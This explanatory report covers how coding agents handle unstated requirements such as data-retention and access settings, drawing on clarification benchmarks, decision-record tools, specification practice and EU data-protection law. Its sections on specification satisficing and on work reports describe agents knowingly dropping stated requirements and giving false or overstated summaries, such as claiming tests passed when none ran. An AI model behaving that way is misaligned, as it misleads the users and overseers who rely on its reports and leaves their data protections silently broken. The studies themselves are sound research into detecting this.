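The tests above use small problems and repairs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of someone who wants a new app. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files, and questions a simulated client who knows all the requirements. Another model checks the client's replies. The agent decides when to stop asking, then builds the software without further help.

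A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants. Its answers show whether a failure came from misunderstanding the client or from bad code. The copy that writes the software never sees these questions, because they could give away a missing requirement.

A task counts as solved only if the software passes every test. GPT-6 Astra solved 67%, Claude Opus 5 solved 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 60%. For two cheaper models, the SWE-Clar team also measured how much the conversation helped:

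| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

These gains are very large, but they probably overstate how much questions would help an ordinary user. The tests require the program to start in a particular way and use particular input and output formats, and the agent had to learn some of these details from the client. A program with a sensible but different format could fail. Someone trying out a medication app in a browser wouldn't care about most of these details.

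The agents also stopped asking early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed between 34% and 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The instructions required the agents to ask, so these figures don't show what they would do unprompted. The simulated client could answer any question about the requirements, so the experiment can't show which questions a real client couldn't answer.

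The timing of the questions also mattered. When the two cheaper models could alternate between asking and coding, their success rates fell to 26% and 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers, but they didn't test this separately.

A correct answer from the client doesn't guarantee correct code. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that the program should reject a malformed history and accept an empty one, but its code converted the malformed history into an empty list and accepted it. Similarly, a client could tell an agent to delete entries after a year, and the agent could still write a deletion routine that never runs.

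### How often agents ask without an order to do so

The closest experimental evidence is from *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 419 incomplete programming tasks, each with a list of key questions, and allowed up to five questions per task. GPT-5.5, with a prompt that let it ask or write code, asked 15.1% of the key questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 31.8%. Claude Code and OpenHands, an open-source agent, asked 6.3% and 8.4%, but both were running a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B. The Claude Code result is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves with Anthropic's own models.

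Fang and colleagues developed a method that raised GPT-5.5's share of key questions from 15.1% to 36.7%, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. This may be because the model already guessed many of the answers correctly, as models often did in Yang and colleagues' study of unstated requirements.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

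When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that the figures may be affected by product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it writes code.

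These rates are consistent with the low ones in the experiment because they measure different things. An agent could ask a question in every sixth turn and still decide all ten open points in the medication app without asking the user.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), estimates who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to build it. The agent's real share may be higher, because a model identified the decisions from the transcripts and could easily have missed ones that neither side mentioned, such as how long to keep data.

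### Why agents seldom ask

One likely reason agents guess instead of asking is that benchmarks give credit for finished programs. Li, Wu and Chang argue that the usual coding benchmark encourages guessing because it gives the agent one complete instruction and one chance to write correct code. Training on benchmark scores could also encourage guessing. *TestJack* similarly suggests that such training may teach agents to skip requirements no test covers.

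Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, offer a way to make this precise, though they studied tasks such as travel planning and customer service, not coding. They start from the same point in a conversation, let the agent ask in some runs and proceed in others, and compare the average results:

value of a question = average score after asking − average score after proceeding

Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline. Asking when the traveller must arrive can improve the choice, but asking which airline the traveller prefers can't, even though the answer provides information. Similarly, suppose a benchmark runs 20 tests on the medication app and none of them concerns retention. If the agent passes 18 whether or not it asks about retention, the question has zero value on this benchmark, or negative value if the benchmark also deducts points for each question.

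Some evidence suggests that rewards change how many questions models generate. The question-writing model of Vijayvargiya and colleagues generated 1.5 questions per task before reward training and 3.0 after. No experiment described here shows that ordinary coding benchmarks made current agents less likely to ask questions, though this is plausible.

Questions also take up the user's time. Anthropic reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026. If the agent asks a question ten minutes into such a turn and the user is away, the work stops. Agents also ask unnecessary questions. Fang and colleagues found that on 80 tasks that needed no clarification, OpenHands asked at least one question in 32.5% of cases.

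Product instructions could lead agents to ask more questions or fewer. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* says the agent asks for clarification "as needed" and can take many steps without approval when the user turns on automatic approval. More than 40% of sessions by very experienced users run in that mode, compared with about 20% for newer users. The agent can still ask questions in that mode, but the mode suits people who want to let it work unattended.

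Instructing an assistant to ask about ambiguous tasks might not help with silent defaults, because a user can clearly describe what to build without specifying how long to keep the data.

Even instructions that encourage questions can discourage questions about privacy and security defaults. SWE-Clar told its agents to ask about decisions that affect their next step and added, "Do not front-load a generic project-wide questionnaire". This is sensible advice for keeping a client's patience, but an agent could easily mistake a list of questions about retention, logs and backups for such a questionnaire.

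### A test that would score a privacy choice

All these experiments measure success by whether the software works as specified, so asking the user about data retention doesn't improve the score unless the specification covers it. Some of SWE-Clar's 512 requirements may concern deleting data, but the paper doesn't report any such group separately.

The method in *CONTRA* could even filter these questions out. It takes two possible answers to a question, has a model write three programs for each, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups give reliably different output. A program that keeps entries for 90 days and one that keeps them for a year would give the same output in a short test, so the method would probably discard a question about how long to keep entries.

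A small change to a task like those in SWE-Clar could fix this. The agent would receive the original two-sentence request for a medication app, but the simulated client would come in two versions. Client A runs a programme of short treatments and wants entries deleted after 12 months. Client B runs a support group for people with chronic illnesses and wants entries kept until the patient deletes them. Neither client mentions how long to keep entries unless the agent asks.

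After the agent finishes, the test enters an invented medicine, moves the app's clock forward and looks for the name in the database:

```python
app.add_entry(patient, "Exampril")
clock.advance(days=400)
app.run_scheduled_jobs()
found = database.contains("Exampril")
```

`found` should be false for client A and true for client B. The agent gets credit only if it passes with both clients, so no fixed retention period can succeed. An agent that picked one of the two policies at random for each client would pass both about a quarter of the time, so the benchmark would need several such pairs. Other pairs could cover administrator access or how long data is kept after a patient closes an account.

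The test should also include a version of the request that already states the retention period. An agent would lose points for asking about it there, so it couldn't succeed by asking about everything. Researchers would record separately whether the agent asked, stated an assumption in its closing message, or gave no sign of noticing the missing retention period. An agent that states its assumption would still fail with one of the clients, but that client would at least know what to change.

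A third client could reply, "I don't know, what do you suggest?" Many real operators would probably say the same. The database test has no right answer for this client, so people would have to judge the agent's reply. A good reply would explain the trade-off in a sentence or two and then suggest a period the client could change later.

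## Experiments with decision records and reports of choices made

An operator who tells the agent to keep entries for a year may want to change that later, and whoever takes over the app may need to know that somebody chose that period. In a long chat, the instruction soon becomes hard to find. Researchers have tried several ways to keep such decisions easy to find. In the most relevant experiment, *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues had programmers design an access-control policy with an agent.

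### Questions, a list of decisions and tests

Aporia is a code editor extension. The programmer types a goal, such as adding access control to a page, and Aporia shows yes/no questions about it, five at a time. In the researchers' example, a website for managing papers submitted to a conference, one question is whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Clicking the question opens a panel with a reason for each answer and links to the relevant code. The programmer picks an answer and can add a comment, for instance that reviewers shouldn't see the authors' names either.

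Each answer goes into an editable list called the Decision Bank. The programmer can also add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about. Aporia writes a set of tests for every entry, and runs them while the agent changes the code. For the medication app, an entry might look like this:

```text
Question:  Can volunteers open a patient's list of medicines?
Decision:  No
Comment:   Except a volunteer the patient has named as a carer
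Tests:     volunteer opens the list      -> refused
           named carer opens the list    -> allowed
           volunteer downloads the list  -> refused
```

In early trials, programmers had to write out their own answers and found it tiring, so the researchers switched to yes/no questions with an optional comment.

### Fourteen programmers and a conference website

The 14 participants were students and professional engineers who knew Python and used AI agents every week. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. The tasks were to decide who may see which details of a paper and to show administrators a ranked list of eligible reviewers. Both tools ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any difference between them didn't come from the model. Claude Code mostly presented a written plan for approval and asked few questions.

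After each task, without looking at the code or the website, participants described the rules they had built. The researchers then compared each description with the code. For the access-control task, they used a grid of four kinds of user and five kinds of data.

| Measure | Aporia | Claude Code | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described rules that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% | Yes |
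| Rules in the code that the participant didn't describe, per person | 1.71 | 2.57 | No |
| Mental demand | 2.50 | 2.43 | No |
| Frustration | 1.79 | 1.43 | No |

Participants also made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions when they used Aporia, which mostly confirms that the tool works as designed, since it is built around questions. They made about three times as many decisions overall, but the researchers had to split chat messages into separate decisions themselves to count these.

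The first row of the table is better evidence. Participants described about 11 rules each, so the percentages amount to roughly seven false beliefs across the group with Aporia and 18 with Claude Code. Kasibatla and colleagues report that contradictions were 79% less likely with Aporia, although the averages in the table differ by only about 61%. The 79% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the task and the order. As the paper describes it, the model doesn't account for one confused person getting several rules wrong, so the result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests.

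The second row is the closest to a count of silent defaults, because it covers behaviour that was in the code but missing from the participant's account. Aporia's advantage there could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 60% reduction to a slight increase. Some participants may also have known about a rule and not thought to mention it.

One participant, P12, wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing". The code did hide most of a paper's details from them, but it had no check on the address that delivered the PDF. In simplified form:

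```python
@app.get("/papers/<id>")       # checks who is asking
@app.get("/papers/<id>/pdf")   # no check
```

Someone testing the page in a browser could easily miss this. The 200-app audit found the same kind of mistake, with protections that covered only part of an app. In the medication app, the open address might belong to an export button. The paper doesn't identify which assistant P12 was using, so the case isn't evidence for or against Aporia.

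After using Claude Code, seven participants expressed doubts about their design only when they had to describe it in the survey. One of them said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Nobody reacted that way after using Aporia.

People don't always think much before answering a question, though. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The same person recorded a decision to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, but the website held no data about mentoring or funding. A decision record can also make an old default look like a choice. Another participant accepted a limit of three reviewers per paper, against their own inclination, because Aporia showed them that the existing code already had it.

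Participants gave the Decision Bank an average of 4.4 out of 5 and the tests 3.3. Eleven of the 14 said they didn't always look at the tests. Not looking at them matters less if the tests are correct, because they still run. But someone who reads only "volunteers can't open a patient's list" can't tell whether the tests also cover the export button.

Aporia can record only decisions that a test can check. Access control and retention periods fit well, but the reasons for choosing one hosting company over another don't. The questions are in plain language, which is promising, but all the participants could program, so the study can't show how well the questions would work for the operator of a support group.

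### Test cases that separate two readings

Tests that an agent writes may not check the point that a request left open. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, measured how often this happens. He had a language model draft small programming tasks that each left one point open, along with two versions of each program that settled the point differently. He kept 40 tasks after automatic checks and a review. Three models then wrote 600 sets of tests from the task descriptions. In 42.7% of the sets, no test distinguished the two versions.

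When Mitsui asked a model where the finished code might differ from what the user intended, it identified the point the request had left open in only four of 30 reviews. When he asked it to review the request instead, it identified the point every time, but in a list that typically had seven items. An operator who received such a list for every feature would soon stop reading them.

Mitsui's alternative is a record he calls a decision pin. A model names an open point, writes two short programs that settle it differently, and looks for an input on which they give different results. The person sees both results and picks one. Suppose the operator of the medication app asks for old entries to disappear, and "old" could mean 90 days or a year. An entry from last week is useless as an example, because both programs keep it. An entry from 100 days ago separates them:

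```text
Open point:  when an entry counts as old
Example:     an entry made 100 days ago
Choice:      still in the database
```

The operator can make this choice without reading code. The agent receives the pin as an instruction, and the pin later serves as a test.

The method produced a usable pin for 34 of the 40 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and for 36 with GPT-5.5. Mitsui then used the pins to classify 703 programs that the models had written without them, and the classifications matched the tasks' own test cases for 96–97% of the programs. In one of the exceptions, a program crashed by accident on a negative number, and the pin classified the crash as a deliberate rejection of the number.

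Programs written with a pin always behaved correctly on the pin's own example, but the model had been given the answer to that example. On other examples, a sentence stating exactly when the rule applied worked as well as a pin. A team that only wants to instruct an agent can therefore write a precise sentence instead. The pin's advantage is that nobody has to write a separate test for it.

Vague rules caused most of the trouble. One recorded decision was that a function should accept decimals, so that an input of 3.5 gives 29.75. Another rule in the same collection required an error for invalid input, and both models rejected 3.5 as invalid. Mitsui asked each model five times to find the rule that conflicted with the decision, and neither ever did. Running the recorded example exposed the problem immediately. A similar conflict could arise in the medication app between "nobody may see another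 person's health data" and an earlier decision to let named carers open the list.

These were tiny functions, and the open points were cases like negative numbers and empty lists. A real app has many more open points, and some of them, such as who should have administrator access, depend on each other. Mitsui also didn't measure how much of a person's time the choices would take.

### Asking an agent where it departed from the request

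Coding agents sometimes knowingly write code that doesn't meet a stated requirement. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied cases in which an agent considers a solution that meets the requirement, then settles on one that doesn't for a reason it finds acceptable.

In one example, an agent had to repair the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted correctly. The agent first planned to change only the failed fields. It then switched to a design that could also overwrite the others, and wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished program failed two of 69 tests.

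An agent that has already accepted such a compromise may see nothing to report when asked about mistakes. Wang and Zhang's method, SatisFix, therefore asks for advice on the task description instead. Just before the agent starts to write code, it receives a message presented as coming from the task's writers, who may revise the task. The message asks where the agent has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and why. A second message says that the first didn't really come from the writers, apologises, and states that the task hasn't changed. The agent must then check each reported choice against the original description.

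To find out which part mattered, Wang and Zhang ran several variants on 113 long programming tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent received before coding | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The question to it as an adviser, then a request to reconsider | 49.6% |
| The question to it as an adviser only | 47.8% |
| A request to check its plan for mistakes | 44.2% |
| The same question asked directly, then a request to reconsider | 43.4% |
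| Nothing | 43.4% |

Asking directly made no difference to the number of tasks passed. The gap between the first and last rows is seven tasks in a single run, though, and results typically varied by about three percentage points between runs. The overall benefit of SatisFix is better established, since it averaged 50.2% over four runs, compared with 44.3% for the unmodified agent. Wang and Zhang counted the reported compromises only for the adviser version, where they appeared in 61 of the 113 tasks. Agents asked directly may also have admitted to compromises and then failed to fix them.

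The experiment covers requirements stated in the task and measures whether the program passes its tests, so any benefit for unstated requirements is an inference. If a request doesn't mention retention, an agent that keeps data forever hasn't departed from the request, and SatisFix's question would probably not reveal that choice. A better question might be "What would the request need to add before you could build it without guessing?", but nobody seems to have tested it. SatisFix also sends the agent's answers back to the agent, whereas an operator would need to see them.

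### How accurately agents report finished work

A coding agent's closing summary is useful for disclosure only if it is true. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

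Some of these claims, such as a wrong count of new files, would matter little to an operator. To see what kinds of claims cause trouble, the researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect. Another agent added a routine to create missing database tables and said that the tables would now exist, but the routine discarded every command it was supposed to run.

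The same mistakes could easily affect data retention. An agent could add a clean-up routine to the medication app and report that entries disappear after a year, even though the routine deletes nothing. The users in this sample had noticed that something was wrong, often because an error came back, but a patient's entry that stays in the database too long doesn't produce an error.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied what summaries leave out. They used the same collection of sessions, so the two studies aren't independent. An agent typically carried out 59 actions and made four claims about them, and its summary covered about one action in eleven on average. Most omissions are harmless, since nobody needs a list of every file the agent read. But some summaries included the claim "All tests pass" when the log contained no test run.

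The researchers also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than the work. This is worrying for an operator who approved a plan with a 12-month limit, because the summary may seem to confirm the limit even if the agent didn't apply it. However, the measurement only sorts actions into six types, such as reading and writing, and compares their order, so it can't show whether a claim about a particular setting is false. The researchers also had a language model judge which claims the logs supported, but it agreed poorly with their own judgements, and they rightly drew no conclusions from its results.

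Narrower tests find fewer problems. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of agent and model six small tasks, three times each. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. It would not have counted a false statement about how long an app keeps data. At least one of the counted behaviors occurred in five of 18 runs with Google's Gemini CLI and two of 18 with Claude Code, but in no runs with most of the others.

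*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, found that problems requiring a user's correction became less common overall over time, while inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Inaccurate reports may therefore have become either more or less common.

Two studies of pull requests (proposed changes that a project's members can review) are more favourable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match the code changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual changes but worse at summarising a whole pull request. Both studies rely on automatic measures of text similarity, which would score "deletes entries after 90 days" and "deletes entries after 900 days" as almost identical.

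A second check can catch many false claims. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the record of the work and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them. With a more detailed procedure based on the common types of false claim, the same model found 87%, and about one in eleven of the claims it flagged was not false. An agent's harness could run such a check before the user sees the summary. This would correct false statements about the retention period but wouldn't add the period if the agent had left it out.

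### Plans and written specifications

Users can see a plan before the code is written, when changes are still easy to make. Tools such as Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit go further than Claude Code's plan mode by keeping a specification, a plan and a task list as files in the project. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who work this way, eight of whom had built such a tool. Most of the other 13 read only parts of their specifications or had another agent review them. One team's tests suggested that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

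Claudino and colleagues tried to find out what a good specification contains. They scored the files of 114 open-source projects and derived 40 practices from the best ones. The resulting framework, EPIC, includes several that would make defaults visible. Writers mark unresolved points, give each security or privacy rule its own entry, and state limits as numbers. For the medication app, this could look as follows:

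```text
PRIV-1  The app MUST delete access logs after 90 days.
PRIV-2  Administrators MUST NOT open patients' entries.
PRIV-3  When a patient closes an account:
        [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: delete at once or after 30 days?]
```

One team uses "must" because an agent might treat "should" as optional. The third entry is the most useful because it stops a gap from looking like a settled choice.

Most of the 15 practitioners who reviewed EPIC agreed with every practice, and ten strongly agreed with separate privacy and security entries. One saw less need for these entries because agents are already "trained to be really guarded about security and privacy". The Amplifying study doesn't support that much confidence, because none of its 12 sessions produced a login limit.

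The evidence that better specifications lead to safer code is weak. Projects in the top third for specification quality had a median of 0.092 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, compared with 0.178 in the bottom third. But the middle third had the highest median, at 0.274, and there was no significant trend across all the projects. The best-specified projects had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with three for the worst-specified, so more people may have been looking for mistakes. The counts come from a static scanner, and such tools often fail to detect missing protections.

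Writing a specification may help mainly because it makes people decide what they want. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the benefits their interviewees described. It would also fit the Aporia results, since participants in that study thought about each rule before the agent wrote any code. Researchers could test this explanation by having people write specifications and withholding them from the agent in half of the cases.

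### Records that go out of date

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways a specification and its code can differ. If the specified login duration is 30 minutes and the agent writes 60, the agent has made a mistake. If the team later changes the limit to 60 on purpose but forgets to update the specification, the specification is out of date. A check can detect the mismatch, but a person has to decide which number is right.

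In the sample of 266 projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded change. This doesn't prove the files were out of date, because some tools write a new file for each change and never edit the old ones, and moving a file can hide its earlier history.

Ghimire and Damian (2026) measured accuracy more directly in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* by checking instruction files such as CLAUDE.md in 3,346 projects. About 2% of statements about file locations were wrong, and when code moved, people or agents corrected 61% of the outdated statements. Rules about which parts of the code may use which others were less accurate. Existing code already broke 33 of 184 such rules when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. "Delete logs after 90 days" is more like one of these rules than a statement about file locations, so it may describe what the team wants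 more than what the app does.

Outdated records can also lead to new mistakes. *Codified Context* (2026) describes at least two occasions when an agent followed an old document and wrote code that conflicted with recent changes. The project now has a script that warns the agent when code has changed but the related document hasn't.

Code comments have the same weakness, and fewer people read them. Yang, He and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a participant relied on a comment describing behaviour that the code didn't have. *Lore* (2026) proposes putting reasons and rejected alternatives in commit messages, the notes attached to each saved change. Each message stays accurate about its own change, but someone who wants the current retention period must find the latest relevant message.

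| Record | Who usually reads it | What happens when the code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan or specification | The person approving it, often in part, and later agents | It goes out of date unless someone updates it |
| Closing summary | The user, usually once | It describes only the work just finished |
| Code comment | People and agents who open that file | It can remain after the behaviour has changed |
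| Decision list | The user, when reviewing or changing a choice | It goes out of date unless someone updates it |
| Decision list with tests | The user reads the list, and software runs the tests | A test fails if it covers the changed behaviour |

A project can also reject changes that make its documents and code inconsistent. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a tool that does this with fixed rules and no language model. It checks, for example, whether the specification declares every connection between parts of the program and whether work marked as finished has supporting tests.

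The project's test still isn't enough to confirm a retention period, because it doesn't cover the hosting company's copies. The medication app could pass its 90-day test every night while the host keeps a copy of the same log for a year.

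## Which choices call for a question, a notice or a fixed safe setting

A decision record is useful only after someone has judged which choices deserve the user's attention. Experiments can't settle that, because it depends on whose interests count and how much an interruption matters. When a request leaves a setting open, an assistant can apply the most protective option, ask the user, or proceed and state its assumption. Each policy works well for some choices but badly if applied to all of them.

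### Always apply the protective setting

The argument for fixed protective settings has three premises:

1. The operator may not know that a choice exists, so a bad setting can stay in place for years.
2. A leak can't be undone, but an operator can relax a setting that turns out to be too strict.
3. For every choice, one setting protects people better than the alternatives.

All three hold for password storage, so the assistant should salt and hash passwords without asking.

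The third premise fails for access logs, backups and per-entry encryption, because each option protects patients from one harm and exposes them to another. The second premise also has exceptions, such as an app that deletes log records after 90 days. Nobody can recover those records, whereas an operator can shorten a long log at any time.

Strict settings can also backfire, because if a closed database table stops the app from working, an agent may later open it to everyone. When the assistant closes a table, it should therefore also grant the narrow access the app needs, such as letting patients read their own entries.

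A fixed safe setting is best limited to choices where everyone affected has the same interests, such as storing passwords as salted hashes, checking permissions on the server and protecting against injection.

### Ask the user

The case for asking rests on the idea that people should make the value-laden choices they will live with. It also depends on the operator knowing things the agent can't infer, such as the patients' six-week course of treatment, and on answering a question now being easier than repairing the app later.

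One objection to asking questions is fatigue. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's description of how its models should behave, warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically. One participant in the Aporia study admitted to doing roughly that. Ten questions after a two-sentence request could easily have the same effect, and the decision record would then present the answers as deliberate choices even though the user hadn't thought about them.

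Another objection is that novices can't answer. In Privacy International's tests, the novice who built the hiking website received explanations that were either vague or full of jargon. Often, though, only the wording is technical:

| Question about the mechanism | Question about the consequence |
|---|---|
| Should I enable row-level security? | May patients see each other's medicines? |
| Do you want soft or hard deletion? | If someone closes their account by mistake, should they have 30 days to get their data back? |
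| What retention period should the access log have? | If someone breaks in, how far back do you need to look? A longer log also shows more of your patients' habits. |

Rewriting a question this way can also show that it was unnecessary. Hardly any operator would want patients to see each other's medicines, so the assistant should prevent this without asking. The other two questions are worth asking, although many operators will reply "whatever is normal". The assistant then has to recommend a setting, and the decision record should show that the operator accepted a recommendation.

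### Proceed and state the assumption

An assistant can notify the user of a choice and keep working. This makes sense if the assistant's guess is usually acceptable, the user sees the notice, and a wrong guess is easy to correct.

The 2025 Model Spec favoured attempting most requests and mentioning what further information would help, unless the task was too unclear or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. If a user asked about popular colleges in Rochester, for example, the model was supposed to assume they meant the city in New York and offer to switch to a different Rochester.

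The main objection to notices is that people don't read them. In one of the Spec's own examples, a developer asks for JavaScript code and wants only code in return. The recommended answer has a comment on the first line with the assumption about where the code will run. That is reasonable for a developer who needs output in a fixed format, but a vibe coder would never see the comment. People who do read a notice may still not act on it, as the experiment with deliberately bad password advice showed.

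A notice can also come too late. A closing message that the app is open to anyone doesn't help if a stranger has already copied the patients' entries. A notice is suitable when the setting is easy to change and tolerable until then.

### A rule for when to interrupt

A simple rule can help decide between asking and going ahead:

ask if p × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the setting the assistant would otherwise choose is wrong for the user, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the burden of interrupting the user. The 2025 Model Spec similarly tells the model to weigh the consequences of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking.

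Suppose an interruption costs the operator €2 worth of time. All the numbers in the table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Choice | Setting without a question | p | L | p × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password storage | Salted hashes | 0.1% | €200 | €0.20 | No |
| Access log | Delete after 90 days | 30% | €5 | €1.50 | No, but mention it |
| Visibility | Anyone with the link | 20% | €5,000 | €1,000 | Yes |
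| Visibility | Invited people only | 60% | €1 | €0.60 | No, but mention it |

The loss in the password row is the harm from using salted hashes when the operator had a good reason to want something else, such as the company's existing login service. It doesn't include the harm from a leak. Operators rarely have such a reason, so the question isn't worth asking.

Visibility appears twice because whether the assistant should ask depends on the setting it would otherwise choose. It should ask if it would otherwise publish the app to anyone with the link. If it would start with invited people only, it may not need to ask. The operator is more likely to want a different setting in that case, but the starting point is safe and takes only a few seconds to change.

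The rule gives a clear answer when the expected loss and the cost of asking are far apart. For the open link, the expected loss is 500 times the cost of asking, so even a very poor estimate would lead to the same decision. For the access log, the two are close, and raising *p* from 30% to 45% would be enough to justify a question. An assistant cannot reliably distinguish those two values.

The rule also assumes that the user's answer will be right. If *q* is the chance that the setting is still wrong after the question, the benefit of asking is (p − q) × L. Suppose a wrong log setting costs €20, and asking an operator who doesn't understand the question reduces the chance of a mistake only from 30% to 25%. Under the original rule, the expected loss is €6, so the assistant should ask. With the correction, the benefit of asking is only €1, which is less than the interruption costs. A clearer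 question could lower *q* enough to make asking worthwhile.

Applying the rule to one setting at a time can also mislead. Ten settings with an expected loss of €1.50 each would all fall below the threshold, but their combined expected loss is €15, while one message covering all ten might take €4 worth of the operator's attention. It therefore makes sense to group the smaller choices in one message and interrupt separately only for the large ones.

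Some questions help with several settings at once. Asking "Will anyone besides you use this app, and will they enter real health information?" helps the assistant judge how much harm weak access control, careless logging and public links are likely to cause. The operator can answer this question without knowing anything about databases.

### Losses outside the conversation

The access-log row counted only the operator's loss. If the wrong retention period also costs the patients a total of €50, the expected loss rises from €1.50 to €16.50 (30% of €55), and under the rule the assistant should now ask the user.

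But the question goes to the operator, who may consider only the €5 when answering. Even if the patients' losses show that a choice matters, the operator may not be the right person to make it. The assistant can mention the patients' interests in the question, or build the app so that patients make some choices themselves, such as whether a carer may read their list. Where patients have no practical way to choose, a fixed limit may protect them better than the operator's answer.

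The cost rule applies only when the user has the authority to make the choice. A volunteer who builds an app for a clinic can't decide for the clinic to publish its records, and one patient can't consent to sharing other patients' records.

The developer of an assistant also has to consider many apps at once. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's report that people create more than 100,000 apps on its platform every day. A default that is wrong for one app in a thousand would then be wrong for more than 100 new apps a day. The company that can change the default for all of them has reason to worry about this pattern, even if no single app's operator has much.

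### What EU law requires

Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to process by default only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data the app collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them.

Article 25 also prohibits defaults that make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. If an operator leaves "Anyone with the link" selected for a list of patients' medicines, the individuals are the patients, and they haven't intervened, even though the operator saw the setting.

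The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published its final guidelines on Article 25 in 2020. They describe a default as the preselected value of a configurable setting. Under the guidelines, controllers should be able to justify how long they keep data, and should limit access to people who need it while ensuring those people can get it when necessary.

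Neither the article nor the guidelines specify how many days to keep an access log. Another part of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, which can be a good reason to keep a log. An operator could probably defend keeping it for 90 or 180 days by explaining why the app needs the data, but saying that the assistant chose the period doesn't explain that need.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of commercially supplied hardware and software to deliver products with a secure default configuration, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. It also requires data minimisation and the recording of relevant internal activity, with a way for the user to opt out of the recording. A product may therefore have to both limit personal data and keep a security log, so the law doesn't remove the conflict between privacy and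 logging.

The act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other requirements, including the one on secure defaults, apply from 11 December 2027.

An Android medication app sold to the public would probably fall under the act, unless it counts as a medical device, which has its own rules. The act generally doesn't cover a website that isn't part of a product or a program someone writes for personal use. The GDPR has a similar exception for purely personal or household activity. The exception would cover someone who records only their own medicines, but probably not an operator who runs the app for a support group.

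### Who is responsible when an assistant wrote the code

Under the GDPR, the operator of the support group's app is probably the controller, because the operator chose to collect the patients' data and decided what to use it for. Under the Board's guidelines, a controller who uses ready-made software should assess its risks and switch off functions that have no legal basis or don't fit the purpose. The same reasoning applies to generated code, so the operator is responsible for the retention period in it even if they have never opened the files.

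The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar effect for commercial products. Its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who has a product developed and markets it under their own name, and using an AI assistant to develop the product doesn't seem to change that.

The assistant's developer has a less direct role, because Article 25 places its duty on controllers and the GDPR only encourages software makers to take data protection into account. But a platform that stores patients' data for the operator normally has its own security duties as a processor, a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. Which company is the processor depends on the service and the contract.

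The law therefore places most of the duty on the person least likely to understand the code. Deng and colleagues call this a mismatch between responsibility and capability, because the agent does most of the design work but the user remains responsible for reviewing and maintaining it. A small charity can't easily check whether a permission rule covers every address in its app, but the assistant's developer can build that check once for all its users.

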